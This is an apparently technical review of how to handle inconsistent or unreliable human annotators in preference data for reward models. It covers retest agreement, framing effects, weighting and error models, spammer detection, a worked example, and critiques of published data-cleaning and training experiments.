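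Framing effects break the assumption that errors are equally likely in either direction. Suppose an annotator judges 80% of pairs correctly and, on the other 20%, chooses whichever response the wording of the question favours. If the wording is the same both times, their retest agreement is 100%, and the formula gives their labels a value of 100%. If the two wordings favour opposite responses, their agreement is 80%, and the formula gives 60%.

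Random label reversals pull the fitted reward gap between two responses towards zero, but a one-sided wording effect shifts it towards the response the wording favours. Collecting more labels then only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. Balancing the wordings can correct this bias, but changing the annotator's weight can't.

### What exclusion gains

Keeping unreliable labels can also distort the reward model, because a standard Bradley-Terry model fits mistaken reversals as if people had found the choice close. If careful annotators choose A 90% of the time, the true reward gap is 2.2. With a retest agreement of 80%, the observed share falls to 81% and the fitted gap to about 1.4.

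Inconsistent labelling shrinks large reward gaps the most. Even if everyone truly prefers A, the fitted gap can't exceed 2.1 when annotators agree 80% of the time, or about 1.0 when they agree 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels would struggle to distinguish a slightly harmful response from a disastrous one when both lose to a good answer.

If the error rate is the same everywhere, the reward model still ranks the responses in the same order. But if the least reliable annotators judged most of the coding pairs, the reward model would learn smaller gaps between responses for coding than for other topics, and training would do less to improve the language model at coding. Removing those annotators would restore the gaps on the remaining coding pairs, but there would be fewer of those pairs.

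### One label per item or several

When each item has only one label, an annotator who clicks at random mislabels half of their items on average, and there are no other votes to correct the errors. Excluding that annotator helps most in this case, but it also removes every prompt they judged. If one of five annotators judged 2,000 of the 10,000 items, re-annotating those items at $0.50 each costs $1,000.

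With several labels per item, an annotator who clicks at random does less damage. Suppose five people judge a clear pair, four of them with a retest agreement of 80% and one clicking at random. The majority is wrong about 3.5% of the time. If the developer drops the random clicker and settles ties between the other four with a coin toss, the error rate is the same. This is because the clicker's vote changes the result only when the other four are evenly split, and a random vote settles a tie just as a coin toss does.

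Exclusion has more effect if the reward model trains on every vote instead of the majority label. If careful annotators choose A 90% of the time, replacing one vote in five with a random guess lowers A's share to 82% and the reward gap from 2.2 to 1.5.

Developers can also value the labels that exclusion discards by what it would cost to replace them through re-annotation. Replacing the information in 2,000 labels from someone with 60% agreement would take 500 labels from people with 90% agreement, at a cost of $250. If the original annotator had 80% agreement, it would take 1,500 labels and cost $750. For annotators with the lowest agreement, it may therefore be cheaper to discard their labels and buy a few better ones than to build a statistical model that salvages them. The new labels should cover the same topics as the old ones.

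### Weighting the loss

To down-weight labels, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each one's contribution to the loss by a weight based on the consistency of the annotator and the item:

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

Here ℓ_i is the ordinary loss for label i and w_i is its weight. They leave open whether the weights are zero or one, which amounts to exclusion, or increase with consistency, either linearly or nonlinearly.

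Under the assumptions behind 2A − 1, weighting each annotator by 1 − 2e, which is the square root of 2A − 1, gives the most precise estimate of a small gap. That weight is 0.77 at 80% retest agreement, 0.45 at 60% and zero at 50%. Using raw retest agreement as the weight would be a mistake, because someone who guesses would still get half the weight of a perfect annotator.

Suppose two annotators each label 1,000 close pairs. One never makes a mistake, and the other has a retest agreement of 60%. The table compares four ways to treat their labels, expressing information as a number of perfect labels:

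| Treatment | Information used | Fitted gap as a share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1,047 | 72% |
| Exclude the less consistent annotator | 1,000 | 100% |
| Weight by 1 − 2e | 1,200 | 83% |
| Include known error rates in the model | 1,200 | 100% |

Even with equal weights, keeping the weaker annotator makes the estimate slightly more precise relative to its size. In a large pool, adding an annotator with equal weight improves precision as long as their 1 − 2e is more than half that of the others. If everyone else has an agreement of 80%, the break-even point is 57.5%. Precision therefore justifies excluding only annotators who are close to guessing. Above that level, the main problem is the shrunken gap, which weighting only partly corrects.

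Weighting has the same small-sample problem as exclusion, but the consequences are milder. An annotator whose true agreement is 80% but who scores 65% on 20 repeats would get a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.77, while a strict pass mark would exclude them. Moving each score partway towards the group average before calculating the weight would reduce the error further.

Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to items with high variance between annotators. That would penalise disagreement even when every annotator gives the same answer each time. An item's reliability weight should instead depend on whether annotators contradict themselves.

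### Estimating each annotator's error rate

Weights reduce the influence of mistakes, while an error model is meant to correct for them. The classic version, by Dawid and Skene (1979), estimates each annotator's errors and each item's true label together. It doesn't require any annotator to judge the same item twice, but several annotators have to judge each item.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels as part of a training method called RGPO. Each annotator has a table of probabilities, known as a confusion matrix. It records how often the annotator answers "A", "tie" or "B" when the true answer is A, when it is a tie and when it is B. The procedure alternates between two calculations:

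1. Given the current tables, calculate the probability of each possible true answer for every item.
2. Given those probabilities, recalculate how often each annotator gives each answer when each possibility is true.

It repeats them until the values settle. For an item with answers y_j from annotators j, the first calculation is

$$P(T=t \mid \text{answers}) = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_j}}$$

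where T is the true answer, π_t is how common answer t is overall, and C^(j)_{t,y} is the chance that annotator j answers y when the truth is t.

For example, suppose there are no ties and A and B are equally likely at the start. An annotator with a 5% error rate chooses A, and two annotators with 30% error rates choose B. The score for A is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855, and the score for B is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. The model gives A a probability of 78%, even though most of the annotators chose B.

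The weakness is the assumption that each item has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe it as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct, but it still affects the scores. If a quarter of annotators always prefer short answers and the rest prefer detailed ones, the model will count many of the minority's choices as errors, even if those annotators never contradict themselves.

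Huang and colleagues also claim that their scores don't unfairly penalise people who judged many ambiguous pairs. The "tie" category covers some of those pairs, but the model has no term for how close a comparison is. When the true answer remains uncertain, any choice counts partly as an error. Their method also drops items that it classifies as ties, so it still loses near-ties.

Other models place the error rate inside the Bradley-Terry formula. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, build on a 2013 method for ranking items from crowdsourced comparisons, Crowd-BT. Annotator k is correct with probability η_k, so the chance that they choose A is

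$$P_k(\text{chooses A}) = \eta_k\,p + (1-\eta_k)(1-p)$$

where p is the model's current estimate of the true preference for A. Suppose p is 90% and an annotator with a reliability of 80% chooses B. The probability that this label is correct is 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31%. In the next training step, the label counts 31% towards B and 69% towards A. The annotator's reliability then becomes the average of these probabilities over all their labels.

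This works even with one label per item, because the model can compare an annotator's choice with what it has learned from similar items. But it can also reverse a valid dissenting answer, since it uses the model's own predictions to identify errors. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true reliabilities if the model's predictions are perfectly calibrated, and warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to incorrect labels. In their simulations, the estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities, but the added noise followed a simple rule of the kind the method assumes.

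When applied to MultiPref, whose training data identify 227 annotators, the method also rated most annotators as reliable and down-weighted the labels of a tail of others. This pattern is closer to a localised failure than the PluriHarms results. However, the test did not compare annotators with their own earlier answers, so some of the down-weighted people may simply have had unusual preferences.

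Language models trained with the method won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which another language model picks the better response. After adjustment for response length, the win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. It isn't clear that estimating individual reliabilities caused these gains, because models trained the same way also gained 3.3 and 7.0 points on other datasets without annotator identities, where Cao and colleagues treated all labels as coming from one person. They did not compare the method with excluding the least reliable annotators.

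### Finding spammers

Spammers are the clearest candidates for exclusion, but they may not answer at random. For two labels, let α be the chance that someone answers A when A is correct, and β the chance that they answer B when B is correct. If α + β − 1 is zero, their answers carry no information about which label is correct. Someone who flips a coin has α = β = 0.5, and someone who always answers A has α = 1 and β = 0, so both score zero. If the error rate is e for both labels, the score is 1 − 2e.

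*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) distinguishes spammers, who answer without effort, from adversaries, who give wrong answers on purpose, and warns that colluding adversaries can defeat methods that assume annotators err independently. If one bot controls three of the five accounts labelling an item, an error model may treat the bot's answer as correct and the two people's answers as wrong.

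Tests with simulated spam can overstate how well a method handles spam, because real spammers may behave differently. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) added up to nine random ratings per item to a dataset of search results. Models that estimated annotators' expertise held up much better than the mean, the median or the majority vote.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested detection methods on two datasets that still included known spammers, the only suitable ones among the 22 they considered. One contains safety ratings of 350 items by 123 people, including 19 spammers. The other is a survey of 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers. For each method, they ranked the annotators by score and removed the lowest.

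On the safety ratings, two of the three methods beat keeping every annotator, and the best results came from removing only the bottom 2–4%. On the survey, no method beat keeping everyone. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. As more people were removed, every method eventually moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators, partly because the methods often removed people who disagreed with the majority. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators when variation in opinion matters.

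That advice concerns methods based on answer patterns and agreement with other annotators, not retest agreement, but it also affects how a developer should design a retest. A person who always clicks "No" will repeat every answer, so the repeated items need to include some that clearly deserve "Yes". For comparisons, swapping the sides of the responses in the retest serves the same purpose.

Pairwise comparisons also let a developer check annotators without showing them the same pair twice. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) suggests correlating each person's choices with the estimated difference between the two items' scores. An attentive person should usually choose the higher-scored item, so a correlation near or below zero is a warning sign. It can also indicate a minority taste, so the developer should check whether a flagged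 person is consistent before excluding them.

### Monitoring annotators while they work

A developer who finds unreliable annotators early will have less data to exclude. To monitor annotators, the developer can have an expert check a sample of their labels or ask them to judge some pairs again. Liu and colleagues compare these two methods.

Expert checks work poorly when reasonable people disagree, because a label that differs from the expert's may still be valid. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator to achieve fairly low error rates. For an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert would have to redo roughly 10% to 50% of a week's work.

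Repeated items needed fewer checks in their analysis, especially on datasets where most comparisons were close. This result depends on their assumption that a pair is close because different people prefer different responses, while each careful annotator nearly always repeats their own choice. If individuals have weak preferences, careful annotators will often change their choice when a close pair is repeated, and much of the advantage disappears.

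Even under favourable assumptions, monitoring takes many repeats. Suppose careful answers match 90% of the time and guesses match 50%. An annotator who is careful on every item will have 90% retest agreement, and one who is careful on 80% of items will have 82%. Telling them apart with an error rate of about 5% in each direction takes roughly 200 repeats. A check with 20 repeats can catch someone who clicks at random, but not someone who is careless on one item in five.

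Liu and colleagues also study how to pay annotators based on these checks. In their economic model, quadrupling the number of repeats cuts the shortfall from the ideal outcome to about a quarter if the bonus is proportional to the agreement rate, but only to about half if the bonus is all-or-nothing. A bonus for repeating answers could encourage annotators to memorise them or to follow a simple rule, such as choosing the longer response. Developers would need to hide the repeats and include pairs on which such rules give the wrong answer.

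### One noise model for four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge annotator-specific Bradley-Terry models and similar methods, but argue that these can't replace their four categories because each kind of answer needs different treatment. In their view, treating all four as different amounts of noise hides the difference between an answer with no information and one whose information depends on the framing. They add that inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms gave lower harm ratings, whereas standard noise models assume that errors have no systematic direction.

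The objection is strongest against models with one reliability score per person. It applies equally to their own weighted loss, which combines several consistency measures into a single weight. Richer models can represent more of the differences. A confusion matrix allows errors to be more common in one direction than the other, and a term for wording can capture answers that depend on framing. A model can also include a probability that nobody has a preference on an item. The evidence for a directional error in PluriHarms is weak anyway, because it depends on the inconsistency ratio.

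But a single label for A doesn't show whether the annotator preferred A, guessed, or clicked on the left out of habit. To separate these causes, both the noise model and the four categories need data from repeats, swapped sides and alternative wordings. If annotators understood the question differently from the developer, no model can correct for this, and Ghafouri and colleagues are right that the remedy is to ask again.

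### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 300 pairs of responses, of which 120 are from everyday chat, 120 give general advice and 60 are about medicine. Three people judge each pair, producing 900 labels at a cost of $450. Six annotators supply 150 labels each. Only Cleo, Dan and Eve have medical training, so they judge all the medical pairs. The dataset is far too small for real training, but it is enough to illustrate the steps.

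To measure consistency, all six annotators judge the same 40 additional clear pairs twice, several days apart, with the order of the responses swapped on half of the repeats. This costs $240.

| Annotator | Repeats that match | 2A − 1 | Value of 150 labels, in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 38 of 40 | 90% | 135 |
| Ben | 37 of 40 | 85% | 128 |
| Cleo | 36 of 40 | 80% | 120 |
| Dan | 36 of 40 | 80% | 120 |
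| Eve | 32 of 40 | 60% | 90 |
| Finn | 21 of 40 | 5% | 8 |

**2. Why the low scorers fail.** Finn chose the same response on all 20 repeated comparisons that kept their order, but on only one of the 20 whose order was swapped. He is choosing by position on every topic, so the failure is localised to him and his labels should be excluded. Excluding them removes about 1% of the information in the dataset.

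Eve, by contrast, matches on all ten medical repeats and on 22 of the other 30. If her errors were unrelated to topic, a split this favourable to medicine would occur about 8% of the time, so this only suggests that she is better at medicine. Dropping her would lose 15% of the information and a third of the medical labels. The developer keeps her labels with a weight of 0.77, the square root of 60%, and weights the other annotators' labels in the same way.

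**3. Framing test.** Ten of the advice prompts have a second wording. The five remaining annotators judge both wordings, and judge one of them twice. This takes 150 judgments and costs $75. Their answers change in 8 of 50 cases (16%) when the wording is repeated and in 15 of 50 (30%) when it differs. Two prompts account for nine of the 15 changes. On the other eight, the rate is 15%, about the same as for repeats.

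The developer reads both versions of each prompt. One prompt asks whether a painkiller is safe, and its second version adds that the user takes blood thinners. These versions aren't equivalent, so the developer keeps both, each with its own label. The other prompt asks about paracetamol in one version and acetaminophen in the other. These are two names for the same drug, so a pharmacist supplies one label for both. Excluding framing-sensitive items would have removed four useful prompt versions.

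**4. Checking suspect items.** The developer picks 20 pairs that annotators had flagged or split on, and the five annotators judge each one twice more, which costs $100. On six pairs, most of the annotators change their choice. Three of these are greetings with interchangeable replies, and one asks for a summary of an attachment that is missing, and both responses make up its contents. The developer drops these four. The developer keeps the other two, which are close choices between a short answer and a detailed one, and counts every vote.

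**5. Check coverage.** Without Finn, 150 chat and advice pairs have two labels instead of three, and the medical pairs are unaffected. Replacing Finn's labels costs $75. The developer also checks that the remaining labels cover every topic and annotator group the project set out to represent.

**6. Comparing results with and without exclusion.** The developer trains one reward model on all the original data, one without Finn's labels, and one on the final dataset. The test pairs come from new annotators and are unfiltered, so they include near-ties and contested cases.

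If careful annotators choose A 80% of the time on a pair that Finn also judged, his random side-clicking lowers A's expected share to 70%. Removing his labels should therefore raise the fitted gap from about 0.8 to 1.4. Finn judged none of the medical pairs, so they can serve as a comparison. If removing his labels changes the medical scores as much as the others, the changes may come from random variation in training, and the developer should repeat each run with several random seeds before attributing them to the filter.

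## Training experiments on filtered preference data

Only the last step of that example, training reward models with and without the excluded labels, would show whether exclusion helped. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they call it an open empirical question whether filtering or weighting by their checks would improve one.

Researchers simulated how filtering would change the labels in PluriHarms. They split the annotators at the median inconsistency ratio, repeatedly drew five people at a time, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points.

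The detailed results support smaller effects than the headline figures suggest. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11 prompts. The headline percentage seems to add the two together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Dropping a random half of the annotators would also flip some verdicts, but the simulation doesn't include that comparison. It also doesn't show that the new verdicts are better than the ones they replaced.

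### Experiments with repeated judgments

No published experiment appears to have compared reward models trained with and without ratings from annotators who failed a retest, or with and without items whose ratings changed with the wording. Two recent studies come close to the first comparison.

In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), participants chose suitable actions for a robot in everyday scenarios and answered 20 of the 1,800 scenarios again. The researchers gave more weight to people whose answers were more stable. They used these weights to combine results on a benchmark, but did not test whether the weights would improve a trained model.

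*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports training a reward model after a retest, using only strong preferences for both training and testing. The model predicted 72.8% of the test choices. Without a comparison model trained on all the preferences and tested on the same pairs, that figure doesn't show whether the filter helped.

Filtering the test data can also raise accuracy without improving the model. The same model's accuracy rose to 83.7% on the half of the pairs about which it was most confident, and to 88.8% on the most confident quarter. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same unfiltered test set for every model.

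The researchers describe 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement for strong preferences, but a model's accuracy can exceed retest agreement. If these people choose their preferred response about 85% of the time, as estimated earlier, a perfect model could predict about 85% of their choices. The maximum would be 74% only if some people always repeated their choices and the rest chose at random.

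### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

The broadest comparison of filters, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), relies on other AI models to find bad labels. Its benchmark, PrefCleanBench, tests 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. In Anthropic-HH, crowdworkers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. PKU-SafeRLHF contains responses to harmful prompts, labeled by people and AI together. Humans labeled HelpSteer2, and GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, so cleaning UltraFeedback can't remove any human preferences.

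Yeh and Li mainly trained Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Its loss for one comparison is

$$L=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

Here y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses, π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability from a fixed copy of the starting model. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. Each term β ln(π/π_ref) replaces a reward score in the Bradley-Terry loss. Deleting a dissenting label therefore has a similar effect in DPO, but DPO results are only indirect evidence about separate reward models.

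The methods fall into three groups:

- An LLM judge, GPT-4o, scores both responses and rejects the label if the losing response scores higher.
- Reward models check the labels. One version rejects the pairs with the smallest score gap in favour of the chosen response. Another has six public reward models vote, and rejects a label if all six, or more than half, prefer the other response.
- Heuristics select data by other features, such as the number of topics and intentions in the prompt, or how much the prompt helps a model predict the response.

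For most of these, Yeh and Li tested both removing the rejected pairs and flipping their labels. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' responses. The table gives the average score for some of the methods:

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models reject the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
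| Flip those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only if all six reject the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove if GPT-4o rejects the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove the smallest reward gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep 6,000 prompts with the most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Yeh and Li tested 13 methods on four datasets, and only removal by majority vote raised the average reward on all four. The reward fell in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Removing pairs with the smallest reward gaps lowered the reward on UltraFeedback at every rate tested, from 10% to 40%. For methods that needed a removal rate, Yeh and Li chose the rate that gave the best results, which makes those methods look somewhat better than they would in practice.

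### Why removal usually beat flipping

Removing pairs gave a higher average reward than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had rejected and 50 that it had kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as greetings, vague questions, or requests for product descriptions that included no product data. Flipping a label can't fix a poor prompt, and some of the flipped labels had been correct before the flip.

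This is some support for dropping generic items and prompts with missing input, though a developer doesn't need a retest to find them.

Yeh and Li's explanation for why the committee did better than GPT-4o alone conflicts with the voting rule. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge picks between them almost at random and keeps half of the pairs, while the committee's votes split and the pair is more likely to be removed. But if six models vote at random, at least four reject the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge.

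On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models reject (the unanimous rule) cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the pairs that most of them reject (the majority rule) raised it to 8.48. This is hard to explain because the majority rule also removes every pair that the unanimous rule removes. The remaining pairs may have interacted in some unexpected way, or the results may vary a lot between training runs. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations.

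### What else changed when the data shrank

The heuristic in the last row of the table keeps 6,000 prompts. On Anthropic-HH, that is less than 4% of the training data, yet the average reward rose from 6.00 to 6.72. The heuristic doesn't check labels, so removing wrong ones can't be the main reason for the increase.

One possible explanation is shorter training. Each model trained for one epoch in batches of 64 pairs, so the small dataset gave about 94 DPO updates and the full one about 2,500. Yeh and Li did not train on random subsets of the same size, so their results do not separate the effect of the selection from that of having less data.

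Yeh and Li also used the cleaned dataset before DPO, to train each model to imitate the chosen responses. Removing pairs with poor chosen responses could improve the model at this stage even if the preference labels were no more valid. Training a separate reward model doesn't include this stage, so part of the gain might not carry over.

Some labels in HelpSteer2 may have been arbitrary from the start. The dataset's 9,125 pairs match the number left after only the first of the two HelpSteer filters, which suggests that it still contained near-ties with no winner. Removing those labels would have lost little signal.

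The gains from majority voting were fairly robust to the training method. With DPO and seven alternatives, the average reward rose in 30 of 32 combinations of method and dataset. The gains were less robust to the choice of language model. With four other base models, the reward rose every time on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but on HelpSteer2 it fell for three and barely changed for the fourth.

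### When models both filter and score

Yeh and Li's second measure, the win-tie rate, is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o judged the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on the original data. This measure favours cleaning because it counts ties as successes. If two equally good models tie 30% of the time and each win half of the remaining comparisons, each has a win-tie rate of 65%. In 24 of the 30 combinations in which cleaning lowered the average reward, the win-tie rate was still above 50%.

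Yeh and Li's evaluation made little use of human judgments. They compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones on 50 Anthropic-HH prompts and reported significant agreement. This is some reassurance about GPT-4o's judgments on that dataset, but they do not report how often people preferred the model trained on cleaned data.

A more basic problem is that the evaluation is circular, because Yeh and Li used reward models to choose which human labels to keep and another reward model to judge the result. If reward models share a bias that people lack, a filter can remove the human labels that conflict with it, and the scores will rise. The main scorer came from outside the committee, and Yeh and Li checked the results with two more, but one of these, QRM, belongs to the same family as a committee member. Even so, on UltraFeedback, QRM gave no cleaning a higher score than all 13 cleaning methods.

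*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how large such a distortion could be. In the 291 pairs with strong preferences, participants chose the response that used their personal memories 45.0% of the time. A reward model given those memories chose that response 81.1% of the time and agreed with participants on 52.9% of the pairs. These figures imply that participants and the model both chose the memory-based response on 39.5% of pairs and the other response on 13.4%.

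If a developer kept only the human labels that matched that reward model's preferences, the filter would discard 47% of the labels, although all were strong preferences. The memory-based response would be preferred in 75% of the remaining comparisons, up from 45% before filtering. A language model trained on these data would learn to use personal memories more than users want, and the reward model would score it highly for doing so.

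Developers already filter preference data by model agreement on a large scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept about 5 million preference pairs partly because other models agreed with their labels. One of those models was a reward model that the developers had trained on human-verified judgments, which gives the filter a basis in human preferences. However, a label can still fail the filter because it reflects a preference that was rare in the verified sample.

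None of the 13 methods in PrefCleanBench uses annotators' identities or repeated answers, so these methods, like the HelpSteer filters, can't distinguish a firmly held minority view from a mistake. Yeh and Li acknowledge that cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. They also note that without ground truth they can't count how many valid labels a method removes or how many bad ones it misses.

### Keeping pairs with large score gaps

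Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on Anthropic-HH and used it to measure the gap between the two responses in each pair. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest gaps, keeping between 40% and 90% of the data, and trained others on random subsets of the same size for comparison. They used each reward model to train a language model.

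This filter uses the size of the gap between the reward model's scores but ignores its direction, so it removes pairs with similar scores even when the response the annotator chose scores higher. The reward-gap method that Yeh and Li tested instead first removes pairs in which the model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one.

GPT-4 compared the language models' responses with the human-preferred responses in the test set. The table gives the win rates for the best selection of each kind, with the share of data kept in brackets:

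| Model | All data | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama-2 7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Selecting pairs with large gaps beat both alternatives for every model. With Llama-2 7B, deleting 60% of the data at random did no harm, and with Mistral 7B, deleting 40% at random gave a win rate 4.5 points higher than using all of it. That difference could be noise, since each win rate comes from 512 responses and has a margin of error of about four points. But without the random control, the whole 10.7-point gain on Mistral would have seemed to come from the choice of pairs.

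The reward models improved less clearly. On a test set of human choices that Lin and colleagues had not filtered by gap, models trained on the selected pairs were about as accurate as those trained on random subsets, though they assigned larger score gaps. Lin and colleagues count this greater confidence as an improvement, but removing close comparisons from the training data will also make a model more confident. The main evidence that selecting pairs helped is therefore GPT-4's judgment of the language models.

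Lin and colleagues also checked whether small gaps correspond to unstable judgments by having GPT-4, in place of people, judge 512 pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half and matched the human label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40%. Pairs that are close for one model thus tend to be close for another. The experiment did not test whether the original annotators would have changed their answers.

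Their theoretical argument for large gaps is weaker than the experiment. It starts from the fact that a single label counts as a full win even if people would choose that response only with probability p. For one pair, the squared difference between the loss with one label and the loss with many is

$$(1-p)^2\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Lin and colleagues conclude that pairs with a high p give the smallest error, but they average the two factors separately, which is misleading because both depend on the same p. For individual pairs, the error expression is zero for an exact tie (p = 0.5), peaks at about 0.08 for a moderate preference (p = 0.78), and falls to 0.02 at p = 0.95.

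### Do difficult pairs help or harm?

Other studies reach conflicting conclusions about hard comparisons. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), researchers split UltraFeedback into three parts by the gap between the two responses' ratings. Models trained on large-gap pairs won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on small-gap pairs. The researchers still argue against discarding the small-gap pairs, citing earlier work in which removing difficult pairs made models less truthful. They instead train on the easier pairs first and look for better ways to use the difficult ones.

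*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found that keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps in DPO's implicit reward beat existing ways of selecting data. This worked best with only 10–15% of the pairs. By contrast, when Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, their reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

The disagreement is partly about what "difficult" means. A small difference in ratings means the rater found the two responses about equally good, and training on such pairs mostly teaches the model that the difference doesn't matter. A small gap in a model's implicit reward means the model doesn't yet separate the responses, though people might find the choice easy, so training on these pairs can teach it something new.

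*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) defines difficult pairs in a third way, as those with high loss on validation data. A model that scores two responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on either label, so a much higher loss means it scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. The label might be a mistake, an unusual but firm preference, or a correct judgment beyond the model's current ability. Training on these pairs made the models worse overall, but in tests of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, larger models benefited from a higher proportion of them.

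This last result limits what the other experiments can show about current systems. Yeh and Li, and Lin and colleagues, used models with at most 8 billion parameters. If larger models can learn from pairs that confuse smaller ones, a filter tuned on a small model would remove data that is useful for training a large one.

### Training with estimated reliability

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO, which uses annotators' identities. It infers each pair's label from estimated error rates, drops ties, and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. RGPO measures reliability by agreement with the inferred consensus, not by retest agreement.

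The baselines gave every annotator equal weight and also dropped ties. Huang and colleagues trained two language models with DPO and two related methods, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without an adjustment for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions. RGPO scored higher in 32 of the 36 comparisons, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. Language models judged the responses, as in the other studies.

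With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DPO, Huang and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on MultiPref:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal weights | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident judgments | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without weighting | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
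| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the inferred labels. Weighting alone did little, and combining it with those labels added about one point. Removing pairs on which annotators reported low confidence, the treatment closest to simple exclusion, gave mixed results.

Inferring labels also excludes data, because pairs classified as ties are dropped from training. Equal weighting classified 12% of MultiPref pairs as ties and RGPO classified 29%, which left RGPO with about 1,750 fewer training pairs. Huang and colleagues conclude that removing ambiguous pairs gave the model a cleaner signal. The gain could equally come from corrected labels on the remaining pairs, or from training on less data. A baseline that drops the same number of pairs at random could test this.

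Huang and colleagues also tested more severe down-weighting. Their full method gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and a pair on which equally reliable annotators split three to one a weight of 0.59. The raw weights for these pairs are 1 and 0.19, with zero for an even split. Using the raw weights erased the gain, leaving win rates of 39.1% and 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2. They attribute the loss to weaker and less stable training. Nearly excluding contested pairs performed worse here than mildly down-weighting them, but smaller weights also reduce the total size of the updates, so the result doesn't isolate the value of those pairs.

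The reliability scores would have been a poor basis for excluding people. On MultiPref, Huang and colleagues traced the lowest scores mainly to annotators who had labelled very few pairs, which made their estimates unstable. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated all the first judgments as one person's, all the second judgments as another's, and so on. RGPO improved most results there too. This result and the gains that Cao and colleagues saw on datasets without annotator identities suggest that some of the benefit comes from treating contested pairs differently, regardless of who judged them.

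### The missing experiment

An experiment on the three exclusion rules would need people to judge the same items twice and different people to judge the results. The following design is one way to run it.

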